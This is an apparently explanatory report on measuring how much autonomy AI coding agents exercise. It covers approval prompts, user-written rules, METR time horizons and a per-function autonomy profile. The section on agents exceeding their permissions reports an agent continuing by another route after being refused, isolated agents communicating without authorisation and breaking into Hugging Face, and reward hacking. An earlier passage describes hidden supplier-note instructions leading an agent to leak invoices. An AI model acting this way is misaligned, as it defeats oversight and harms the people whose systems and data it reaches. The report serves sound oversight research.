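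The developer may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, someone had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (some reports evidently fell into both groups). The approved actions in the 31 reports would look supervised in a log.

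A request can also be harmful only because of earlier steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

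They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
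| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, although the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the most helpful prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Two records could both be marked "approved by user" even though the users had seen very different evidence.

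### Rules written in advance

One possible remedy is to let people set rules before the agent starts, when they aren't in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages without being asked.

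One group approved or denied every action. A second relied on an AI model that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. A third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
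|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked the least overreach. The difference from approving each action was statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time compared with approving everything.

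The rules mostly postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then often said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually. Anyone counting approvals in a log would therefore classify 90 per cent of the overreach as human decisions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking them how much control they had wouldn't have revealed the problem.

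Some of those approvals may have been real decisions, however. The assistant asked 31 participants in the rules group for approval to phone the airport and confirm the flight. All of them said yes, and they may have thought it was a good idea. Other approvals look more like lapses. Before the task, participants had answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the overreach actions that later came up for approval, but they approved 24 of those 56. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, and Yan couldn't determine why they said yes.

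The simulation also involved no real money or data. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the first, fully randomised sample showed a similar pattern.

### Supervising without approving

A person who approves nothing may still supervise an agent well, in ways that don't require a permission prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 52 per cent that they check the result at the end, and 51 per cent that they set limits in advance. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, identifies moments when users correct the agent, reject its work or report that something is broken.

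Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. The developers rarely monitored agents live, partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. One said they read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Even if that developer leaves auto-approve on while the agent works, they may have more control over the finished program than someone who approves fifty prompts without reading them.

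Reviewing the work later doesn't change how much autonomy the agent exercised while doing it. The agent still chose and ran the commands by itself, and if one of them deleted a customer database, the review won't restore it. A record should therefore list the approval of individual commands separately from the approval of the finished work.

Review after the agent has finished its work can also be superficial. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often skimmed the agent's work, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on tests is efficient if the tests are good, but an agent that misunderstands a request may write tests with the same mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks. Participants often missed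 these defects and felt highly confident, but they readily noticed faulty work when a check failed.

### What a record would need

A log can't show directly whether someone would have refused a worse request. It could, however, include evidence about whether they understood the request, had time to judge it and had the power to stop it. For each approval, the software could save exactly what the person saw, how many requests they had already answered that day and, after a refusal, what the agent did next. Four other indicators would help, though each can mislead:

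| Indicator | What might suggest real control | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Enough time to read the request | The person may have been making coffee, or may know the command well enough to judge it at once |
| Refusal rate | Some refusals, especially of risky requests | A low rate may reflect a reliable agent, and a high one indiscriminate suspicion |
| Edits made | Changes to the agent's plan, command or code | The changes may be cosmetic, and good work may need none |
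| Inspection of the output | Opening the changed files or running separate tests | An open file may go unread, and a careful reader may still miss the fault |

Decision time is most useful for ruling out careful review. Nobody can read a forty-line command in half a second, but a long delay is only weak evidence that someone read it carefully. In Yan's experiment, people with their own rules took about nine seconds per prompt and people asked to approve every action took about eight, yet the group with their own rules approved more of the overreach. The groups saw different mixes of requests, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

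The refusal rate depends on both how many requests are bad and how many of those the person catches. If 3 per cent of requests are bad and a developer catches them all, the refusal rate is 3 per cent. It is also 3 per cent if 22 per cent of requests are bad and the developer catches 13.6 per cent of them, the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Both calculations assume that the developer never refuses a good request. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to say no, but plans may also need changing more often than single commands do.

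Edits are better evidence that a human decided when they change what the agent does. A participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues described long exchanges made up mostly of replies such as "this did not work, fix this". Each reply would count as an intervention, even though the person had barely considered the agent's work.

Inspecting an agent's work can make people more confident without improving their judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent shows of its work and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to record whether people find known faults as well as whether they looked at the work.

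Planted tests like Anthropic's do this because the researcher knows which requests a careful person should refuse. Companies could also follow *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and asking people to explain their agreements as well as their disagreements. The planted requests would need to include subtle cases like the invoice file, because someone who spots an obviously destructive command might still approve a subtle one. One test per developer could give a useful estimate for a team of several hundred, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a particular approval was a real decision.

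## Do agents exercise less autonomy than they could, or more than they were given?

An agent may do less on its own than it could, because its users step in or give it only small jobs. It may also do things nobody permitted. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic argued that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Testing this claim requires comparing the usage records with a measure of capability. The best-known measure is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

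### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR hires specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person:

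P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon has at least an 80 per cent chance of success only on tasks that take a person 75 minutes or less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty by the hours a person would need, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

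When Anthropic published its study, the relevant time-horizon estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The interval was wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

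METR has since changed its tests, and on 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models are still improving quickly on tasks whose answers software can check. Also in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

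Two re-analyses from late 2026 give reasons to read any time horizon cautiously. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change their growth rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take thirty. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

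### Five hours against 42 minutes

Anthropic compared the horizon of nearly five hours with its 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. The turn is about a seventh as long, but this ratio doesn't show how much of the agent's ability users let it exercise, because the five hours are human working time and the 42 minutes are machine running time. Anthropic concedes this difference and, in a footnote, rightly declines to reason across the two metrics. Yet in the main text it concludes that they "together" suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

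If Opus 4.5 works seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a task at its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes. The longest turns would then match its horizon, and there would be no overhang. If it works only three times as fast, the task would take 96 minutes, and there might be an overhang. METR doesn't publish exact speeds, because they vary with the set-up and the company running the model. The horizon is also uncertain, so the speed at which the overhang disappears could be anywhere from 2.6 to 29 times a person's.

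The horizon also describes tasks that the agent fails half the time, and few developers would leave an agent alone with a task it was that likely to fail. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more before it is worth automating. Its test tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas a developer's project may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing context or a correction. At least some of those interruptions presumably gave the agent information it needed.

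A short turn may mean only that the task was small. Someone who asks for a one-line correction and gets it in 45 seconds hasn't restricted the agent's autonomy.

### Fewer interventions and more success

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This comparison avoids the mix of human and machine time, but it doesn't show that the agent's autonomy lagged behind its ability, only that both increased. If success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the agent was still failing most of the hardest tasks and probably needed more help. If it rose from 45 to 90 per cent, there may well have been room for more autonomy.

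The two figures also cover different work, since the interventions are averaged over sessions in general and the success rate is for the most difficult category only. Interventions per session could also fall because people started splitting their work into more, shorter sessions.

Anthropic's better argument is that the longest turns grew steadily longer between model releases. If people gave the same model longer jobs in December than in October, and it did them equally well, they had been underusing it in October. Showing this would require turn lengths for each model and some measure of whether the longer turns succeeded, but the published trend combines all interactive use of Claude Code.

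### Evidence from real work

OpenAI has published figures that use human working time for both the task and the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
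|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark would predict for the same models. Naam treats the OpenAI figures as data on how staff actually use AI, not as test scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. They are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the difference is very large. For the best models in September 2026, Naam extrapolates a task length of 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

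Anthropic would expect a gap like this if people were giving agents less autonomy than they could handle. Naam attributes it to the benchmark, which leaves out the messiness of real work. OpenAI's rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because a researcher's intervention lowers the rate by the same amount whether it interrupts a run that would have succeeded or rescues one that was failing.

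A test by the research group Epoch AI supports Naam's explanation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so a manager there would have good reason to keep checking the models' work.

Any overhang is also likely to vary by function. OpenAI's estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A team that supervised both equally closely could be spending too much time checking the monitoring and too little checking the code.

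Users may meanwhile be closing any gap that existed. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. Like METR's horizon, this measures tasks by human working time. It shows that users are growing more ambitious, but not how many of these tasks Codex completed or how closely anyone watched.

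### How to establish the gap

An experiment could test for an overhang directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with close to the right design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

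Researchers could keep the model the same and randomly vary how closely people supervise it. One group of users would approve every command, another would work as usual, and a third would leave the agent alone until it finished. If the third group's results were as good as the others', with no more damage, the usual supervision was stricter than the task required. If they were worse, people had good reason to step in. The experiment would need many kinds of task, since a result for one program is weak evidence about legal research or payments.

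Companies with usage records could also replay interrupted sessions. They would copy the project as it stood just before a person stepped in, let the agent continue in an isolated environment, and have someone judge the result without knowing whether it had human help. If the agent finished 70 of 100 interrupted jobs acceptably, most of the interruptions weren't needed to complete the work. The company might still want people to step in if one of the 30 failures would have deleted a customer database.

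### Autonomy as success on complex tasks

Some researchers use the word "autonomy" for capability itself. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the highest level of task complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is a threshold the user chooses, such as 80 per cent.

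Wang and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the number of steps in it. An automated procedure groups the small actions in a record of an agent's work, such as mouse clicks, into steps with a purpose, such as adjusting the fonts of a title. It then groups those steps into larger pieces of work, each of which counts as a task. They prefer the number of steps to human completion time, which depends partly on the ability of the people being timed. To check the complexity levels, they had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6 per cent of comparisons.

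Suppose an agent has these success rates:

| Complexity (steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 90% | 70% | 82% | 55% |

The agent's autonomy is 4 at a threshold of 80 per cent, even though it fails nearly a third of three-step tasks. Its autonomy drops to 2 if the threshold is 85 per cent. Uneven results like these are plausible. Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on the simpler tasks.

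The data are recorded runs from 43 benchmarks. Even in software engineering, where agents do comparatively well, they succeeded much less often as tasks became more complex. The benchmarks contained few tasks with more than six steps outside computing, business and office work, so they offer little evidence about harder work in most fields. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, agents built on Claude did better than those built on GPT models, mainly on tasks of medium complexity.

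Wang and colleagues call the measure a "capability boundary", which is the better name. Claude Code would get the same score for the developer who uses auto-approve and the one who doesn't, because the score comes from benchmarks and not from their sessions. Someone could also leave an agent with a score of 2 running all night on a twenty-step job, and it would exercise a lot of autonomy and probably fail. The measure is more useful for deciding how much autonomy to grant. If a task is too complex for an agent to reach the threshold, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into simpler ones.

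### When agents exceed their permissions

Software usually enforces some of an agent's limits, while others are only instructions the agent is supposed to follow. Suppose a developer tells Claude Code not to touch the customer database but leaves the password in a file it can read. If the agent uses the password to test a fix, it has broken its instructions without bypassing any technical barrier, and the log might show only an ordinary command.

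Refusing permission doesn't always stop an agent either. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down Codex several times, then watched it carry on by another route. Agents sometimes get past technical barriers too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated without authorisation, and that many had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They broke into the real company, although they were taking part in a test and not working for a customer.

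High scores on capability tests don't rule this out. METR has to check its time-horizon runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. More capable models may make fewer accidental mistakes but still be better at finding ways around a restriction.

An agent can exercise less autonomy than it was given in one task and more in another. Suppose a company allows an agent to release code but forbids it from opening customer records. Over a month, the developers handle every release themselves, but the agent opens the records three times while tracing a fault. An auditor who read only the settings would overestimate the agent's autonomy in releasing code and underestimate its autonomy with customer data.

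Agents can exercise more autonomy than their permissions allow, and measurements that assume otherwise are most wrong in the cases that matter most. To find those cases, an auditor would need to compare each action with the instructions in force at the time, using logs that the agent can't alter. The logs should include blocked attempts, since an agent that tried and failed to access a customer database forty times would otherwise look the same as one that never tried.

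## How do the measures compare on the same deployment?

Even with a perfect log, an auditor would have to choose how to measure autonomy. A hypothetical case shows how much the result depends on that choice.

A web shop's checkout has stopped accepting some orders, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent runs on the developer's computer, with internet access and no limit on the number of steps. It may read and edit files and run tests without approval, and each command appears on the developer's screen. The software blocks the agent from deploying changes to the live shop until a person approves them.

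The agent works for nine minutes and traces the fault to expired discount codes. It then stops to ask whether a shopper with an expired code should see an error message or pay the full price. The developer picks the full price. The agent works for another three minutes, asks for approval to deploy the fix, gets it and deploys. It has made 40 tool calls, 39 of them without approval:

| | First turn (9 min) | Second turn (3 min) | Total | Approved |
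|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and logs | 14 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Editing files | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Running tests | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Deploying | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All tool calls | 29 | 11 | 40 | 1 |

### Seven results for one repair

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | Level 7 for 39 calls, level 5 for the deployment |
| Four stages | (7, 7, 7, 7) for 39 calls, (7, 7, 7, 5) for the deployment |
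| User-role levels | L3 or L4 |
| Code inspection | Higher autonomy on actions, environment and orchestration; middle on human in the loop; lower on observability |
| Turn duration | 9 minutes and 3 minutes |
| Calls without approval | 97.5% |
| Model-given score | Perhaps about 5 out of 10 for the deployment |

The last figure is a guess based on Anthropic's API data, where Claude's ratings for the group of actions that release bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8. Claude might rate this deployment quite differently.

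The ten-level scale gives no single level for the session. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that Sheridan and Verplank's original title confined the table to "a single elemental decisive step", so the analyst has to decide what counts as a step. If each tool call is a step, nearly all are at level 7. If the whole repair is one step, it is at level 5, because the agent prepares a fix and a person approves it before it reaches customers. The choice about discount codes is at about level 3, because the agent offered two options and the developer selected one. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough.

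The four stages show a little more about where the person came in. The developer's approval lowers the agent's autonomy rating for carrying out the action, if the coder counts approval there, and their answer about discount codes lowers the rating for selecting a decision. But a coder who goes through the log call by call would miss that answer, because it wasn't a tool call.

The user-role level depends on what the agent asked. It asked how the shop treats expired codes, which is a question about preference and fits L3 in the scheme by Feng and colleagues. If it had asked for a missing password instead, L4 would fit, even if the turns, calls and approval were the same.

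Asking for help is a sign of more autonomy on some scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which an L2 agent carries out well-defined subtasks alone, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that study sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they appeared to be only L2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. The checkout agent's question is some evidence for L3 on Mirsky's scale. The same question makes the agent look less autonomous when measured by turn duration, because it splits twelve minutes of work into two shorter turns.

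Code inspection would give the same result whether the agent had deployed nothing that day or fifty approved fixes, because it describes the settings, which didn't change. The method by Cihon and colleagues also relies on settings in the AutoGen framework, so a rater assessing another product would have to find the nearest equivalents.

Counting approvals and human involvement produces almost opposite figures. In its API study, Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in some way in each call. For the checkout repair, Claude could reasonably answer yes for all 40 calls, because the developer's request is part of the conversation. An analyst could then accurately report that a person was involved in 100 per cent of the calls and approved 2.5 per cent of them.

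Two software vendors, VirtusLab and GitKraken, each have a measure called the *Agent Autonomy Score*, but only GitKraken's would count this repair. VirtusLab counts a task only if the agent takes it from assignment to merge (when a change joins the main code) with no human intervention. The repair counts as zero because the developer answered a clarifying question. GitKraken rates how often a developer runs sessions with ten or more tool calls, so the repair would count even if the developer had approved all 40 calls.

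### Changing one thing at a time

Small changes to the case show what each measure responds to.

| Change | Ten-level scale | User-role level | Code inspection | Turn duration | Calls without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may deploy without approval | Deployment rises from 5 to 7 | Still L3 | Human in the loop probably goes from middle to higher | Same | 100% |
| The agent never asks about preferences and picks the full price itself | That choice rises from 3 to 7 | L3 becomes L4 | Same | One turn of about 12 minutes | Same |
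| Everything runs twice as fast | Same | Same | Same | 4.5 and 1.5 minutes | Same |
| The agent combines the 39 unapproved calls into 9 scripts | Same levels, fewer steps | Same | Same | Same | 90% |
| The developer approves the deployment without reading the request | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The shop's customers would probably care most about the first change, because a faulty fix could then go live without anyone's approval. Yet it shifts the share of unapproved calls by only 2.5 percentage points and does not affect turn duration. The careless approval does not change any of the measures.

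The fourth row is possible because a single tool call can include many actions. When an agent runs a test script, its transcript shows one call, but the script may open hundreds of files and contact other computers. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a way to record these actions by logging the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system. For the checkout repair, this log would show whether any of the twelve test runs contacted the shop's payment processor.

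### Calls, sessions and deployments

The differences grow when researchers combine many sessions. Suppose a study covers two deployments, one with a single session of 900 tool calls, none of them approved, and the other with 100 sessions of one call each, all approved.

| Unit | Without approval | Total | Share without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Session | 1 | 101 | About 1% |
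| Deployment | 1 | 2 | 50% |

All three percentages are correct. The 90 per cent figure would help a company work out how many unapproved commands its monitoring software has to check. The 1 per cent figure describes what typically happens when someone starts the agent. An insurer who wants to know how many customers run agents unsupervised would need the 50 per cent figure.

Researchers who sample tool calls can recover the other figures if they know which session and deployment each call came from. To estimate the share of sessions, they weight each call by 1/n, where n is the number of calls in its session. The 900 unapproved calls have a total weight of 900 × 1/900 = 1, and the 100 approved calls have a total weight of 100 × 1 = 100, so the unapproved share is 1/101. If n is instead the number of calls in the deployment, each deployment has a total weight of 1, and the share is 50 per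 cent.

Anthropic can't make this correction for its API data, because it can't tell which calls belong to the same session. Its later study of Claude Code samples sessions instead, so the results of the two studies could differ even if people supervised agents identically in both.

Counting by session also requires a rule for sessions that mix approved and unapproved calls, such as the checkout repair. Depending on the rule, one unapproved call could make the whole session count as unsupervised, or one approval could make it count as supervised. It would be more informative to classify sessions only by the function of interest, such as by whether any deployment went ahead without approval.

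Even the counts depend on rules. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses sixteen archived coding sessions, nine from Claude Code and seven from a rival product, Cursor. Its rules remove duplicate tool calls, which appear when the software summarises a long conversation, and count subagents' calls separately. They also exclude automatic messages that the log records under the user's name. The sixteen sessions contained 162 messages from people, and the nine Claude Code sessions contained 59 events in which software automatically sent the agent back to work. Counting those events as human messages could make the total over a third too high. In the checkout repair, if one automatic reminder came halfway through the first turn and was counted as human input, the longest stretch without human input would appear to be four and a half minutes instead of nine.

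### The measures side by side

According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The table leaves out benchmarks because they don't measure supervision, and it adds the inventories of published tools. The costs are rough judgements.

| Measure | What it observes | Who can collect it | Cost | Known reliability | Main blind spot | Purpose it suits |
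|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale and four stages | Who selects, approves and carries out each step | Anyone with a record of the session | High, since someone must code every step | Apparently untested on deployed agents | Whether the person pays attention | Describing one function closely |
| User-role levels | The role the design gives the user | Anyone with the product or its documentation | Low from documents, high from tests | Apparently untested on deployed agents | Which function needs approval | Labels and rules before release |
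| Code inspection | Settings, limits and available tools | Anyone with the code | Low | Kappa of 0.64 overall, 0.30 for actions | What happens in use | Checking defaults and permissions |
| Tool inventories | Tools that developers publish | Anyone | Low | Kappa of 0.7 for sorting tools by type | Whether agents use the tools, and who approves | Early warning of new uses |
| Turn duration | Time from start to stop | AI companies, and customers who keep logs | Low once logs exist | Precise, but definitions differ | What the agent decided | Finding unusually long runs |
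| Calls without approval | Approvals in the log | AI companies, and customers who keep logs | Low once logs exist | Depends on the counting rules | What each call did | Tracking one function over time |
| Model-given scores | An AI model's reading of each call | AI companies, and customers who keep transcripts | Moderate | Unclear; the same model overcounted human involvement | Oversight outside the transcript | Choosing what to investigate first |

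The user-role levels take a lot of work to test because an assisted evaluation may need up to five rounds of tasks to establish that an agent is L1. A company that uses the risk scheme by Liu and colleagues can avoid these rounds because its assessor can ask the agent's developers.

Reliability figures can also look better than they should if all the raters see the same evidence. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents, on a scale of eight levels. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. *AgentStripes* grades engineering rather than autonomy, but autonomy ratings could easily have the same problem. If one rater saw the checkout agent's settings and another saw its log, both could apply the scale correctly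 and still disagree.

### A profile by function

Recording each function separately would preserve most of what the seven results leave out. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, for example, nine of the people who built the model rated AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of task from L1 to L5, and the team then agreed on a level for each. Running experiments and deployment reached L4, while designing the model's architecture stayed at L2, so the team concluded that one level for the whole workflow would be less accurate. Although the builders were rating their own work, an average of L3 would clearly have described neither task.

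The profile below is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it. It records five things about each function:

- whether the agent may perform it without approval
- how often the agent did so
- the longest the agent went without human input while performing it
- whether someone could undo the result
- how good the evidence is

"Human input" means a message, approval or interruption from a person. The time excludes any period when the agent was waiting for a reply.

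The evidence grades follow SIPRI's weapons researchers, who graded their sources, and Naik and colleagues, who keep each rating separate from the strength of its evidence. Grade A is a record that the agent couldn't alter and that covers the whole action. Grade B is a record that covers only part of the action, such as a log that includes a test script's name but not what the script did. Grade C is documentation or someone's recollection.

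| Function | Allowed without approval? | Done without a person | Longest time without human input | Can someone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and logs | Yes | 18 of 18 | 9 min | Nothing to undo, unless a file contains secrets | A |
| Editing the shop's code | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 min | Yes, from the saved version | A |
| Running tests | Yes | 12 of 12 | 9 min | Probably | B |
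| Choosing how discount codes work | No rule | 0 of 1 | None; the developer chose | Yes | A |
| Deploying the fix (critical) | No | 0 of 1 | None; approval came just before | Partly; the old version can return, but orders already placed stand | A |
| Opening customers' orders (critical) | Unclear | None recorded | Unknown | No, if the data has left the company | C |

The last row comes from asking the developer, who thinks the agent has no access to live orders but has never checked. None of the seven measures would have drawn attention to that assumption. The row for tests gets a B because nobody logged what the test scripts did, and one of them might have opened live orders.

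The A for deployment means there is good evidence that somebody clicked "approve", but not necessarily that they understood the fix. A fuller version would include what the developer saw, how long they took and whether they opened the changed files.

The time column also needs careful interpretation, because the developer may have been reading every command as it appeared. It gives the longest stretch rather than the average because an agent that checks in every minute all day and then works alone all night would have a low average.

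### Objections to the profile

A profile with six rows is harder to use than one number, because a buyer can't rank twenty products by reading twenty tables and a government can't plot a table on a graph. But averaging the levels into one number assumes that they are evenly spaced and that the dimensions are equally important. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which averages levels across seven dimensions, warns that nobody has shown either to be true. Anyone who needs a number can still calculate one from the profile by choosing weights.

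A number for one row of the profile would often be more useful than an average. A government could track the share of deployments in which agents release code without approval, and a company could adopt a rule that no agent may take an irreversible action alone. Both are easier to interpret than a rise in average autonomy from 5.1 to 5.4. However, the profile can't rank every pair of agents. For a large system it could also run to hundreds of rows, so in practice the assessor would list the critical functions separately and group the others.

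A second difficulty is that AI companies hold much of the data. This matters less for a single deployment, because the web shop can keep its own logs and knows its own settings. The sessions in *Ask, Don't Equip* came from transcripts and exports rather than an AI company's internal records, and Jellyfish Research, an outside firm, calculated turn durations from activity data that Claude Code produces. But the available records vary. Cursor's exports didn't show which model had written each message or separate the agent's questions from its other output.

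Where there are no logs, researchers could ask users, but they would need better questions than most surveys contain. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) studied teams in one software organisation. Of 33 people who answered one version of its questionnaire, 32 said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The question didn't distinguish what the agent could do from what respondents used it for, or establish how closely they supervised it. A survey for the profile would need separate questions on capability, use and supervision, and its answers would get a C.

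Figures for a whole industry are harder to collect. Volunteers can't represent every customer of an AI company, and companies have little reason to publish numbers that make their products look poorly supervised. Regulators would probably have to require summary counts for a short list of critical functions. Without such a rule, the profile would work for individual deployments but not for national statistics.

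Logs also contain customers' details, passwords and unpublished code. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how coding agents use computing power, shows how to publish records without most of this information. It replaces the names of users and projects with consistent pseudonyms and removes the text of messages and tool calls, leaving their lengths and timestamps. The remaining data still show that agents made about 11 tool calls per request on average. The checkout agent made 20, nearly twice as many.

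The profile needs slightly more than TraceLab's published data, because someone has to label each call as an edit, a test or a deployment. The company could add the labels before removing the text, but outsiders couldn't then check them, so an independent auditor would need confidential access to a sample of the original text. Logging at the operating-system level makes the problem worse, because file and website names can themselves be revealing.

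A record of how long each developer took to approve each request also poses a risk to the developers, because managers could easily use it to rank them. GitKraken's score already applies to individual developers. Developers who know that their manager sees their approval times may approve requests faster, or leave a request open for a minute without reading it. Companies should therefore report the profile for the whole deployment and leave out individual times.

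### Testing the profile

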